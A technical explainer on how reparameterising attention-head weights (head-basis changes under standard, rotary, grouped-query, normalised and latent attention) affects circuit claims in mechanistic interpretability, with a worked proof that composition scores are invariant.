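# Reparameterising transformer weights: composition scores and the basis-dependence of circuit claims

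## What it means for a circuit claim to depend on the basis

A transformer is the neural-network architecture behind most current language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities through layers of learned matrices, whose entries are the model's weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what procedure a trained model follows from its weights and the intermediate vectors they produce. Their findings often take the form of a circuit, a small set of components that together do some identifiable job. However, many different sets of weights describe exactly the same model, and a finding about a circuit can hold for all of them or only for the set that training produced.

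### The residual stream and the attention head

At each token position, a transformer carries a vector of d numbers called the residual stream. It starts as a vector that represents the token, and every layer computes something from it and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and later layers can access the work of earlier ones only through it. By convention, a component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the vector by one of its matrices, and "writes" to the stream when it adds a vector.

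Two kinds of layer do the reading and writing. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately. An attention layer moves information between positions using several attention heads that run in parallel. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers often study, d is 768, and each of the 144 heads works in only d_head = 64 dimensions.

A head has four matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V have d_head rows and d columns, and W_O has d rows and d_head columns. The residual stream at position i is a column vector x_i. The head computes a query q_i = W_Q x_i, and for every position j up to i it computes a key k_j = W_K x_j and a value v_j = W_V x_j. The attention score is the dot product q_i^T k_j divided by the square root of d_head. A softmax turns the scores for position i into positive numbers A_ij that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The head multiplies each v_j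 by A_ij, sums the results, multiplies the sum by W_O, and adds the output to the residual stream at position i.

Substituting the definitions into these steps gives two expressions:

- score before scaling: q_i^T k_j = x_i^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_j
- output of the head at i: the sum over j of A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

The four matrices therefore affect the rest of the network only through two d × d products, the query–key matrix W_QK = W_Q^T W_K and the output–value matrix W_OV = W_O W_V. W_QK determines where the head attends, and W_OV determines what it moves from there. The products are far larger than their factors, so models aren't run in this form, but it is better for analysis. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) shows the converse, that under conditions on the ranks of the matrices, the two products at each head characterise an attention layer completely, up to the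 order of the heads.

This account omits biases (constant vectors that many models add to queries, keys and values) and the normalisation layers that rescale the stream before each read. Omitting normalisation is more serious, because biases only add terms to keep track of.

### The induction circuit

A circuit claim is a claim that certain components do a certain job and, usually, that information passes between them along certain connections. Researchers commonly arrive at such a claim by removing components until only those that preserve the behaviour remain. Sheng and Fu (2026) note in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that researchers often read the remaining components as the mechanism behind the behaviour. Researchers can also arrive at a circuit claim by inspecting the weights directly.

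The induction circuit is the standard example. Suppose a text contains the name "Ada Lovelace" at positions 4 and 5, one token each, and "Ada" comes up again at position 20. A model with an induction circuit will raise the probability of "Lovelace" as the next token. Two heads in different layers produce the effect:

1. At position 5, a head in an earlier layer attends to the position just before. This is the previous-token head. It adds W_OV x_4 to the stream, so that the vector at "Lovelace" now also carries a trace of "Ada".
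2. At position 20, a head in a later layer (the induction head) forms a query from "Ada". The key at position 5 contains the trace, so query and key match and the head attends to position 5.
3. The output–value matrix of the induction head copies what it finds there, "Lovelace", towards the prediction.

The two heads are connected by the term x_20^T W_QK² W_OV¹ x_4 in the later head's score for positions 20 and 5, where superscript 1 marks the earlier head and 2 the later one. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the earlier head's output feeds into the later head's keys. They found it in a two-layer model without MLPs and checked their account on random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, although ordinary statistics about which word follows another don't help with random tokens.

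The algebra is harder to follow in larger models, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined an induction head by what it does on repeated random sequences. Weights can still provide evidence, however. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compared the directions that each head's W_O can write to in GPT-2 small with the directions that later heads' key matrices can read, without running any text through the model. They found high overlap between induction heads and previous-token heads such as L4H11 (head 11 of layer 4) and L5H6.

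### Rewriting the weights of an unchanged model

If we double every entry of W_Q in one attention head and halve every entry of W_K, each query becomes twice as long and each key half as long, so their dot products don't change. (Any query and key biases must be scaled the same way.) The attention pattern and the head's output stay the same, and the model gives the same probabilities for every input. But the norm of W_Q has doubled, and its ratio to the norm of W_K has quadrupled.

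A reparameterisation, which physicists call a gauge transformation, is a change of the weights that leaves the model's output the same for every input. Doubling W_Q and halving W_K is the simplest case of a larger family, the head-basis changes, which replace W_Q by A W_Q and W_K by A^(-T) W_K for any invertible d_head × d_head matrix A. The two factors cancel inside W_QK. As *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) states, the attention scores therefore do not change, and neither does anything computed from them. The value and output weights can be changed in the same way with a second matrix B. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer of 110 million parameters, though some position-encoding schemes reduce this number.

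A model's orbit is the set of all weight settings that reparameterisation can reach from it. Training stops at one point in the orbit, but the model behaves the same at every point. Engineers sometimes rank heads by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, then delete the lowest-ranked heads. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, shows that this ranking can change along the orbit, because scaling a head's queries by c and its keys by 1/c scales the corresponding gradients by 1/c and c. Kim applied different scales to different heads in 66 tests on language-understanding classifiers. No predicted label changed, but in the median test other heads replaced two of the top three. Several methods for compressing models also move them along their orbits, because they first rescale or rotate the weights.

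### Basis-dependence

A measurement is basis-dependent if its value differs between two members of the same orbit. A claim is basis-dependent if it is true of one member and false of another. The norm of W_Q is a basis-dependent measurement, and "this head has the largest query weights in its layer" is a basis-dependent claim. The entries of W_QK, by contrast, are the same after any head-basis change.

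Such dependence can be hard to spot. In their original diagram of the two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues meant to plot the size of the product W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V, where the first two matrices come from the later head and the last two from the earlier one. A software error moved W_Q^T from the front of the product to the back, or made a similar shift. They later published a correction, in which the link from the previous-token head to the induction heads remained and some further links appeared. The shifted product also depends on the head basis. By the algebra above, a head-basis change turns W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T into A^(-T) (W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T) A^T, whose size can change whenever A stretches some directions more than others. The scalar test of doubling and halving would not have revealed this, because the two factors cancel.

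Basis-dependence is also easy to confuse with the problem of one set of weights having several explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) enumerates candidate explanations for very small networks that compute logical functions, and finds incompatible ones that satisfy the same criteria. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) observes that researchers speak of "the induction circuit" as a single object, although structurally distinct circuits can implement the same computation. In both cases the explanation varies while the weights stay fixed, whereas basis-dependence concerns different weights for the same model. A claim can have either problem without the other.

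### Three kinds of claim

Whether basis-dependence is a fault depends on what the claim is about.

**Claims about the function** concern only inputs and outputs. For example, the model raises the probability of "Lovelace" after a second "Ada". Reparameterising leaves the function unchanged by definition, so these claims must stay true under every reparameterisation. If such a claim becomes false, there was a mistake in the reparameterisation.

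**Claims about the internal computation** describe what happens between input and output, for example, that the induction head finds its target using what the previous-token head wrote. These claims should survive every head-basis change, because the attention patterns and the vectors that heads write stay the same. They should also survive a rotation of the residual stream, where the architecture allows one, provided that every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream is rotated to match. The vectors then have new coordinates, but the same heads pick up the same signals. Reordering the heads in a layer should change only the head labels in these claims.

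Requiring an internal claim to survive every edit that preserves the output is too strict. If a head's W_O is zero, we can give it any W_QK, and so any attention pattern, without affecting the output, yet a claim about where that head attended was still meaningful. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) uses a definition that excludes such edits by requiring that the rule for the change be invertible and that it can be stated without knowing the weights. That seems the right standard for internal claims. Claims about how *strongly* one head reads another remain a hard case, because strength requires some measure of length in the residual stream, and a change of basis that stretches the stream alters lengths.

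**Claims about the stored numbers** describe the weight file, such as the claim that the largest entry of a head's W_K is in row 12. They need not stay true when the weights are reparameterised. They can be true and useful, for instance to an engineer who must store the weights at lower precision. It is a mistake to use them as evidence for another kind of claim, such as inferring from large key weights that a head matters a great deal to the model. Kim's general rule is that a measurement taken from a single projection matrix describes the representation, not the head.

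### Activations with and without a privileged basis

The same distinction applies to activations, the intermediate vectors that a model computes as it runs. Elhage and colleagues classify a transformer's activations by whether they have a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture encourages meaningful features to line up with individual coordinates.

| Activation | What one coordinate stands for | Privileged basis |
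|---|---|---|
| Tokens at the input, scores for tokens at the output | one item of the vocabulary | yes |
| Attention pattern | one source position | yes |
| MLP activations | one neuron | yes |
| Residual stream | nothing that the architecture fixes | no |
| Queries, keys, values and their weighted sums | nothing that the architecture fixes | no |
| Vector that a head writes | nothing that the architecture fixes | no |

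MLP activations have a privileged basis because the layer applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Applied to the vector (1, −1), it gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the effect of ReLU depends on the basis. An attention head applies no such function to the coordinates of a query or a key. It only takes their dot product, which stays the same when both vectors are rotated together.

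Evidence for the induction circuit is safer to state in terms of attention patterns than individual key coordinates. If the head attends from position 20 to position 5, it still does so after any change of the head's basis. But the key vector has no privileged basis, so if coordinate 12 signals that the preceding token was Ada, a rotation inside the head will spread that signal over all 64 coordinates.

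The table describes what the architecture encourages in the simplified model without normalisation. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) points out that a full transformer block, with its normalisation layers, is not invariant under arbitrary changes of basis in the residual stream. Training may also favour certain coordinates where the architecture favours none.

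Measurements of composition fall between the clear cases. The composition score, the usual measure of how strongly a later head reads an earlier head's output, uses only W_QK and W_OV, which no head-basis change can alter. But Yamagiwa and colleagues report that the score changes substantially when researchers simplify the weights in a routine preprocessing step before analysis. If a circuit claim rests on such a score, which rewritings of the model's weights must it survive, and how much does surviving them establish about the model?

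## Working out which changes of basis a model allows

Before testing a circuit claim against rewritings of a model, a researcher needs to know which rewritings leave the model's output unchanged. A plain attention head allows every head-basis change, but many newer models put extra operations between the weight matrices, and most of these operations rule out some of these changes. In every case, the researcher can find out which changes are allowed by writing down what the head computes, inserting a matrix and its inverse, and checking whether any operation between them stops them from cancelling.

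### Queries and keys

With biases, the query at position i is q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q and the key at position j is k_j = W_K x_j + b_K. Take any invertible d_head × d_head matrix A, and let A^(-T) be the inverse of its transpose. Replace W_Q and b_Q by A W_Q and A b_Q, and replace W_K and b_K by A^(-T) W_K and A^(-T) b_K. Then:

1. The new query is A W_Q x_i + A b_Q = A q_i.
2. The new key is A^(-T) W_K x_j + A^(-T) b_K = A^(-T) k_j.
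3. Their dot product is (A q_i)^T (A^(-T) k_j) = q_i^T A^T A^(-T) k_j = q_i^T k_j.

For example, in a head with d_head = 2, take q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1), whose dot product is 5. Let A have rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), so that A^(-T) has rows (1/2, 0) and (−1/2, 1). Multiplying the query by A gives (4, 2), and multiplying the key by A^(-T) gives (3/2, −1/2), so the dot product is still 5. Multiplying the key by A instead would give (7, 1) and a dot product of 30.

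If A is a rotation, its transpose is its inverse, so A^(-T) = A and the same matrix rotates both queries and keys. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025), which is about merging separately trained models, uses this special case and gives each head one rotation for queries and keys and another for values and outputs.

The query bias must be transformed too, which is easy to forget. If b_Q stays the same, the score contains b_Q^T A^(-T) k_j instead of b_Q^T k_j, and the attention pattern changes. In a model like GPT-2, the key bias doesn't need to be transformed, because b_K could be any vector without affecting the attention pattern. It adds q_i^T b_K to the score, which is the same for every source position j, and a softmax gives the same result when all its inputs shift by the same amount, as *Architecture Before the Formula* notes.

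### Values and outputs

Take a second invertible matrix B. Replace W_V and b_V by B W_V and B b_V, and replace W_O by W_O B^(-1). Then:

1. The new value is B W_V x_j + B b_V = B v_j.
2. Attention weights are plain numbers, so the weighted sum of the new values is B z_i, where z_i is the old weighted sum.
3. The head writes W_O B^(-1) B z_i = W_O z_i, as before.

The output bias b_O is added after W_O, so the change of basis leaves it as it is. We can also set b_V to zero and add W_O b_V to b_O without changing the output. The attention weights for a position sum to one, so b_V contributes the constant vector W_O b_V whatever the attention pattern.

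A and B are independent, and each head has its own pair. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists both families for multi-head attention. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* divides out all invertible changes on the value–output side but only rotations on the query–key side, so some of the query–key freedom remains.

These identities hold in exact arithmetic, but stored weights are rounded. Koike-Akino (2026), in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, searched among equivalent weights of small language models for versions that compress better. In the strictest setting, he accepted a rewriting only if the stored model showed exactly zero output error on sampled inputs. Some rewritings passed, but others that were exact on paper met only a small error tolerance once stored.

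### Whether there are any other changes

Head-basis changes leave the model's function unchanged. If other changes to the weights do too, a finding that survives every head-basis change could still fail under one of them. Ruling this out for a single attention layer requires showing that two layers that compute the same function have the same query–key and output–value matrices, and that two heads that share these matrices differ only by a head-basis change.

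Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2025), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, prove the statement about products. Suppose an old head and a new head have the same W_QK, with the maximum possible rank, d_head. The rows of the old W_K and the rows of the new W_K then both span the row space of W_QK, which has dimension d_head. Two bases of one space differ by exactly one invertible matrix C, so the new W_K is C W_K. Substituting gives W_Q^T W_K = (new W_Q)^T C W_K. The rows of W_K are linearly independent, so W_K cancels on the right, and the new W_Q is C^(-T) W_Q. This is a head-basis change with A = C^(-T). The same argument works for W_V and W_O.

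The statement about functions comes from *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*. Its central theorem is that if the outputs of heads whose query–key matrices all differ add up to zero for every input, then all their output–value matrices are zero, so such heads can't cancel each other out. If two layers compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives zero for every input, so each head in one must pair with a head in the other that has the same query–key and output–value matrices. The layers can therefore differ only by head-basis changes and the order of their heads.

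The proof requires three conditions: d_head is at most d, all the products have rank d_head, and no two heads in a layer have the same W_QK. The last condition matters because two heads with the same W_QK always have the same attention pattern, so they affect the model's output only through the sum of their outputs. In GPT-2 small, their values would form one vector of 128 numbers, and any invertible 128 × 128 matrix could mix them. The theorem covers only layers without biases, so the bias shifts described above are additional to the changes it allows.

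*Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026) observes that the conditions fail only where certain polynomials in the weights are zero, which is true for almost no weights. Trained weights could still fail the conditions, because training does not draw weights at random. Henry and colleagues suggest, from their analysis of a single layer without softmax, that training may favour attention of very low rank. For a particular head, it is safer to check that the d_head-th largest singular value of each of W_QK and W_OV is well above rounding error.

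Wang and Wang extend the result to a broad family of architectures that includes GPT-2, BERT, LLaMA and Qwen. For standard attention, they prove that the complete set of changes consists of an invertible A and an invertible B for each head, combined with reorderings of the heads. Their proof assumes that the projection matrices have full rank and that "head-wise attention controllability" holds, which presumably means that suitable inputs can vary each head's attention pattern separately. In tests on pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, changes in the set preserved the outputs to machine precision, which confirms the algebra. Changes outside the set produced large errors, but this rules out only the changes that Wang and Wang tried, so the claim that the set is complete depends on the proof.

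Leo van Nierop had derived the head-level changes in 2024, in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, but he left open whether his list was complete. His list also included a rotation of the residual stream, which acts on all layers together and depends on how the model normalises the stream. Wang and Wang describe the set of allowed changes for a whole model as the product of the sets for its layers, which leaves out this rotation. Their result is therefore best read as a complete account of attention layers. Henry and colleagues offer a conjecture for stacked layers and checked it numerically on two-layer networks with one head per layer and no residual connections.

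### Counting the free dimensions

A matrix A of size 64 × 64 has 4,096 entries, and we can choose each of them freely as long as A stays invertible. The same holds for B. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this gives

144 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648 free dimensions.

All of these count, because two different choices of A always give different weights when the products have full rank. So about 1 per cent of the model's 124 million parameters are redundant. Van Nierop's total for GPT-2 is 1,473,409, which is higher by 293,761 because it includes the dimensions of his rotation of the residual stream.

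A rotation in 64 dimensions has 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 free parameters. Rotations of queries and keys and of values therefore account for 580,608 of the 1,179,648, a little under half. Testing a claim only with random rotations leaves out the rest, which are the changes that stretch and shear.

### Reordering the heads

An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order makes no difference. Moving head 11 to position 3, along with all its matrices and biases, leaves the model's output unchanged. A GPT-2 layer with 12 heads has 12! = 479,001,600 possible orders. These add nothing to the dimension count, because no continuous path connects one order to another. A head can't move to a different layer, where it would read a different residual stream.

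The order in which head reorderings and head-basis changes are applied matters. Doubling the queries of head 1 and then swapping heads 1 and 2 leaves the doubled queries in position 2. Swapping first and then doubling the queries in position 1 doubles those that started in head 2. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) describes the combined changes as a wreath product, which keeps track of this order, whereas *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* describes them as a direct product, in which the order would not matter. Both descriptions give the same set of equivalent weights, but code that applies several changes in a row has to use the right order.

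### Rotary position embeddings

A head also needs information about token positions. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token vector at the input. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) considers the similar case of fixed sinusoidal vectors and points out that adding them only shifts the input to attention and doesn't affect the allowed changes of basis. LLaMA, Qwen and many other current models instead use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which act inside the head, between the query and the key.

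*AdaRoPE* (2026) gives a compact definition. RoPE divides the d_head coordinates into pairs and gives each pair its own frequency θ_f = b^(−2f/d_head), where f counts the pairs from zero and b is typically 10,000. At position m, it turns each pair of coordinates in the query and the key by the angle mθ_f. Call the whole operation R_m. It is a d_head × d_head matrix with 2 × 2 rotations along its diagonal. Turning the query by R_i and the key by R_j gives the score

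(R_i q_i)^T (R_j k_j) = q_i^T R_(j−i) k_j,

which depends on position only through the distance j − i. The matrix W_QK alone now describes a head only at distance zero, since at distance t the score uses W_Q^T R_t W_K.

Suppose we replace W_Q by A W_Q and W_K by A' W_K, with the biases to match. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) works out what the two matrices must satisfy:

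1. The scores stay the same if A^T R_t A' = R_t for every distance t.
2. At t = 0 the rotation is the identity, so A^T A' is the identity too and A' = A^(-T), as before.
3. Putting this back gives A^T R_t A^(-T) = R_t, or A^T R_t = R_t A^T. After transposing, we find that A must commute with every R_t: applying A and then the rotation has to give the same result as applying them in the opposite order.

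We only need to check R_1, because every R_t is a power of it. We divide A into 2 × 2 blocks, where A_fg maps pair g to pair f. The condition requires that rotating by θ_g and then applying A_fg gives the same result as applying A_fg and then rotating by θ_f. The frequencies are all different and run from one radian downwards, so A_fg must be zero whenever f and g differ, and A can't mix the pairs. Within a pair, the matrices that commute with the rotation have rows (a, −b) and (b, a), so they scale the pair by one factor and rotate it by one angle.

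Each pair thus keeps two free numbers, and a head keeps d_head. Wang and Wang find the same reduction, from d_head² dimensions to d_head, in a companion paper, *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (2026). With d_head = 64, the query–key freedom of a head falls from 4,096 dimensions to 64. If A scales a pair by r and turns it by φ, then A^(-T) scales it by 1/r and turns it by φ. Doubling all the queries and halving all the keys therefore still leaves the scores unchanged, as Kim notes. A random rotation of the whole head preserves the score of a position with itself, where the distance is zero, but changes the scores at other distances.

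Van Nierop overlooks this restriction when he counts 201 million redundant dimensions in the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. His formula gives that total for 80 layers of 64 heads of size 128. The heads contribute 167.8 million of these dimensions, split equally between the query–key and value–output pairs. Rotary embeddings reduce the query–key half from 83.9 million to about 655,000 but leave the value–output half unchanged, because they do not act on values.

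When a model allows fewer changes of basis, more claims about its circuits are independent of the basis. In a rotary model, a signal in the keys stays in its frequency pair under every allowed change, so the claim that a head matches tokens using its slowest-turning pairs does not depend on the basis.

If m pairs share one frequency, A may also mix those pairs, and its block for them has 2m² free numbers. Some models rotate only some of each head's coordinates, and A may apply any invertible matrix among the rest.

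### Grouped-query attention

While generating text, a model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. Grouped-query attention reduces this memory use by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. Each query head still has its own W_Q and W_O, but the group has one W_K and one W_V.

If we replace the shared W_K by A^(-T) W_K, we must replace every W_Q in the group by A W_Q with the same A, since all of these queries are multiplied with the same keys. Similarly, if we replace W_V by B W_V, we must replace every W_O in the group by W_O B^(-1). Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) prove in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* that the model allows no other changes near a given set of weights. They assume that the matrices have full rank and that no two heads have the same query–key product. Standard attention is the special case with one query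 head per group.

Their theorem doesn't cover distant members of the orbit, such as those with reordered heads. Whole groups can be reordered, and so can the query heads within a group, but each query head must stay with the keys and values it uses. The theorem also leaves out rotary embeddings, which most models with grouped queries have. Kim notes that the groupwise changes remain available. Under both restrictions, each group has one A, which must commute with the position rotations. Consider a layer with 32 query heads of size 128 in 8 groups. With separate keys and values and no rotary embeddings, it would have 32 × 2 × 128² = 1,048,576 free dimensions. With sharing and rotary embeddings, it has 8 × 128 = 1,024 for queries and keys and 8 × 128² = 131,072 for values and outputs, about an eighth as many in total.

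*Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) applies the shared change of basis to transfer skills between two models. Before the transfer, it rotates one model's queries and keys to align them with the other's. For each group, it uses singular value decomposition to find the single rotation that brings all the query matrices and the key matrix as close as possible to their counterparts. In a model with rotary embeddings, the rotation would also have to stay within the frequency pairs to preserve the attention scores.

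### Normalised queries and keys

Some models rescale each query and key to a standard length before taking the dot product. Apart from a constant factor and the tiny number added to avoid dividing by zero, the score is then q_i^T k_j / (|q_i| |k_j|). If we again replace W_Q by A W_Q and W_K by A' W_K, a score of zero must stay zero for every pair of vectors, so A^T A' must be a multiple of the identity. The length of A q must also be in fixed proportion to the length of q, so A must be a rotation multiplied by a number, and A' must be the same rotation multiplied by a possibly different number.

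General invertible changes are therefore no longer allowed, because they stretch some directions more than others and the normalisation depends on vector length. The overall scales of W_Q and W_K are now independent, so doubling W_Q leaves the model unchanged even if W_K is not halved. For d_head = 64, the allowed changes have 2,016 + 2 = 2,018 dimensions. B can still be any invertible matrix, because the values are not normalised.

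Many of these layers also multiply each coordinate by a learned number after normalising. A rotation would turn those numbers into a full matrix, but the layer stores only one number per coordinate. If the product of the learned query and key numbers has a different size for each coordinate, the only changes we can make, apart from the overall scales, are to reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. These changes preserve the individual coordinates of a normalised key except for their order and sign, so claims about those coordinates depend far less on the choice of basis than they do in GPT-2.

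The Qwen3 models normalise queries and keys and also use rotary embeddings. If the normalisation had no learned gains, the allowed changes of basis would be one rotation per frequency pair and the overall scales, which gives 34 dimensions for a head of size 64. With learned gains that differ within each pair, A can rotate a pair only by multiples of 90 degrees, and for odd multiples the pair's gains must also be swapped. If heads share their gains, all of them must make that swap together.

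### Latent attention

Latent attention, which DeepSeek's recent models use, saves memory by storing a short vector c_j = W_D x_j for each position. Each head computes its own keys and values from it as k_j = U_K c_j and v_j = U_V c_j, so the head's full key matrix is U_K W_D and its full value matrix is U_V W_D. A and B work as they do in a standard head, with U_K and U_V in place of W_K and W_V.

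The basis of the compressed vector c_j can also be changed. For any invertible matrix C, we can replace W_D by C W_D if we also replace U_K and U_V by U_K C^(-1) and U_V C^(-1) in every head of the layer. This leaves the keys, the values, W_QK and W_OV unchanged. If the layer normalises c_j, as in DeepSeek's models, C must be a rotation multiplied by a number.

The layer handles position separately, because a rotation between the query and U_K would prevent the model from working directly with the compressed vectors. It gives each head a few extra query coordinates with rotary embeddings, and all heads share one rotary key. Because the key is shared, these coordinates allow only one scaling and one rotation per frequency pair for the whole layer. They can't mix with the other coordinates, which do not rotate. This derivation shows that these changes are safe, but not whether they are the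 only safe ones.

### Allowed changes by architecture

In each row of the table, W_K is multiplied by A^(-T) where W_Q is multiplied by A, and each bias is transformed in the same way as its matrix. Heads within a layer can always be reordered, as long as heads that share keys and values stay together.

| Architecture | Allowed query–key changes | Allowed value–output changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention, position added at the input (GPT-2) | any invertible A for each head | any invertible B for each head |
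| Rotary embeddings | for each head, one scaling and one turn per frequency pair | any invertible B for each head |
| Rotary embeddings on part of the head | as above on the rotated coordinates, any invertible matrix on the rest | any invertible B for each head |
| Grouped queries without rotary embeddings | one invertible A for each group | one invertible B for each group |
| Grouped queries with rotary embeddings | for each group, one scaling and one turn per frequency pair | one invertible B for each group |
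| Normalised queries and keys, no learned scales | one rotation shared by W_Q and W_K, with a separate overall scale for each | as without normalisation |
| Normalised queries and keys, learned scales that differ | separate overall scales, reordering and sign flips of coordinates | as without normalisation |
| Normalised queries and keys with rotary embeddings | separate overall scales, one turn per frequency pair (only in steps of 90 degrees if learned scales differ within the pair) | as without normalisation |
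| Latent attention | any invertible A for each head on the unrotated coordinates; one scaling and one turn per frequency pair for the whole layer on the rotated ones; C for the compressed vector | any invertible B for each head; the same C |

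## Computing composition scores, and why head-basis changes leave them unchanged

The composition score measures how strongly a later attention head reads what an earlier head writes. It has three versions because the later head can read that output into its queries, keys or values.

### Three kinds of composition

The formulas come from expanding what the later head computes. We ignore MLP layers and normalisation for now. Let o_i be the vector that an earlier head adds to the residual stream at position i, so that the later head reads x_i + o_i instead of x_i. Its attention score for positions i and j, before scaling, is

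(x_i + o_i)^T W_QK² (x_j + o_j),

where superscript 2 marks the later head and superscript 1 the earlier one. This multiplies out to four terms:

- x_i^T W_QK² x_j, which doesn't involve the earlier head
- o_i^T W_QK² x_j, where the earlier head contributes to the query
- x_i^T W_QK² o_j, where it contributes to the key
- o_i^T W_QK² o_j, where it contributes to both

The vector o_j is W_OV¹ times a weighted sum of earlier stream vectors. The third term therefore contains the product W_QK² W_OV¹, and the second contains (W_OV¹)^T W_QK². The later head also moves part of o_j to other positions, and the product for that step is W_OV² W_OV¹. Elhage and colleagues define one score for each of these three products. Write ‖X‖ for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of X:

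- query-composition: ‖(W_QK²)^T W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ ‖W_OV¹‖)
- key-composition: ‖W_QK² W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ ‖W_OV¹‖)
- value-composition: ‖W_OV² W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_OV²‖ ‖W_OV¹‖)

The query formula uses the transpose of the product in the expansion, which rearranges the entries without changing the norm. None of the scores covers the fourth term, where the earlier head contributes to both the query and the key at once. Every score lies between 0 and 1, and the denominators remove overall scale, since doubling W_OV¹ doubles both the numerator and the denominator.

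Query- and key-composition change where the later head attends, while value-composition changes what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues point out that with value-composition, the pair acts like one additional "virtual" head. The virtual head's attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its output–value matrix is W_OV² W_OV¹.

### Proof that the scores are invariant

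A head-basis change leaves each head's W_QK and W_OV unchanged, because A cancels inside W_QK and B cancels inside W_OV. This is true even if the two heads use different matrices A and B. All three composition scores are computed only from W_QK and W_OV, so they don't change either.

The proof makes no assumption about rank, and A and B do not have to be rotations. It also applies to anything else computed from W_QK and W_OV, such as their ranks and singular values.

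The invariance fails for a score that uses the individual matrices. Yamagiwa and colleagues include a simplified score of this kind as a baseline, with W_K² in place of W_QK² and W_O¹ in place of W_OV¹. Rotations inside the heads leave it unchanged, but general invertible changes do not.

### A worked pair of heads

Take a residual stream with d = 3 and heads with d_head = 2. The later head has

- W_Q with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0)
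- W_K with rows (0, 0, 2) and (1, 0, 0)

and the earlier head has

- W_V with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0)
- W_O with rows (0, 1), (0, 0) and (2, 0).

Multiplying out gives W_QK² with rows (0, 0, 2), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and W_OV¹ with rows (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0). Each has norm √(4 + 1) = √5, so the denominator of both attention scores is 5.

For key-composition, W_QK² W_OV¹ has rows (4, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), so its norm is √17 and the score is √17/5 = 0.825. For query-composition, (W_QK²)^T W_OV¹ has only one nonzero entry, a 2 in its last row, so the score is 2/5 = 0.4. Computing the value-composition score would also require the later head's W_V and W_O.

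We rewrite the later head in two ways, both starting from the original weights. The first is a rotation by 45 degrees, where A has rows (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71) to two decimals. A rotation equals its own inverse transpose, so the same matrix multiplies W_Q and W_K. The second is a shear, where A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and its inverse transpose has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1).

| | Original | After the rotation | After the shear |
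|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of W_Q | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71, 0), (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) |
| Rows of W_K | (0, 0, 2), (1, 0, 0) | (−0.71, 0, 1.41), (0.71, 0, 1.41) | (0, 0, 2), (1, 0, −2) |
| ‖W_Q‖ | √2 | √2 | √3 |
| ‖W_K‖ | √5 | √5 | 3 |
| Rows of W_QK | (0, 0, 2), (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) | the same | the same |
| Key-composition | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| Query-composition | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

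The rotation changes the entries of W_Q and W_K but keeps their norms, while the shear changes both. The simplified score also happens to start at 0.825, because W_K² W_O¹ has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). The rotation leaves it unchanged, but the shear raises it to 0.856.

### When a score is large or small

The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part reads the stream along one direction, multiplies what it finds by a strength (the singular value), and writes the result along another direction. Suppose the later head's matrix reads along unit vectors v_i with strengths σ_i, and the earlier head's W_OV writes along unit vectors u_j with strengths τ_j. As Yamagiwa and colleagues derive, the squared composition score is then

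the sum over i and j of p_i q_j (v_i^T u_j)²,

where p_i is σ_i² divided by the sum of all the squared σ's, and q_j is defined from the τ's in the same way. The p's add up to one, and so do the q's. The factor (v_i^T u_j)² is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions.

A score is therefore large when the later head reads most strongly from the directions that the earlier head writes to most strongly. In the example, the earlier head writes along the third axis with strength 2 and along the first with strength 1. The later head's key side reads the same two axes with the same strengths, which gives a score of 0.825, the highest possible for matrices with these singular values. The query side reads the first axis with strength 2 and the second with strength 1, so it picks up only the weaker signal.

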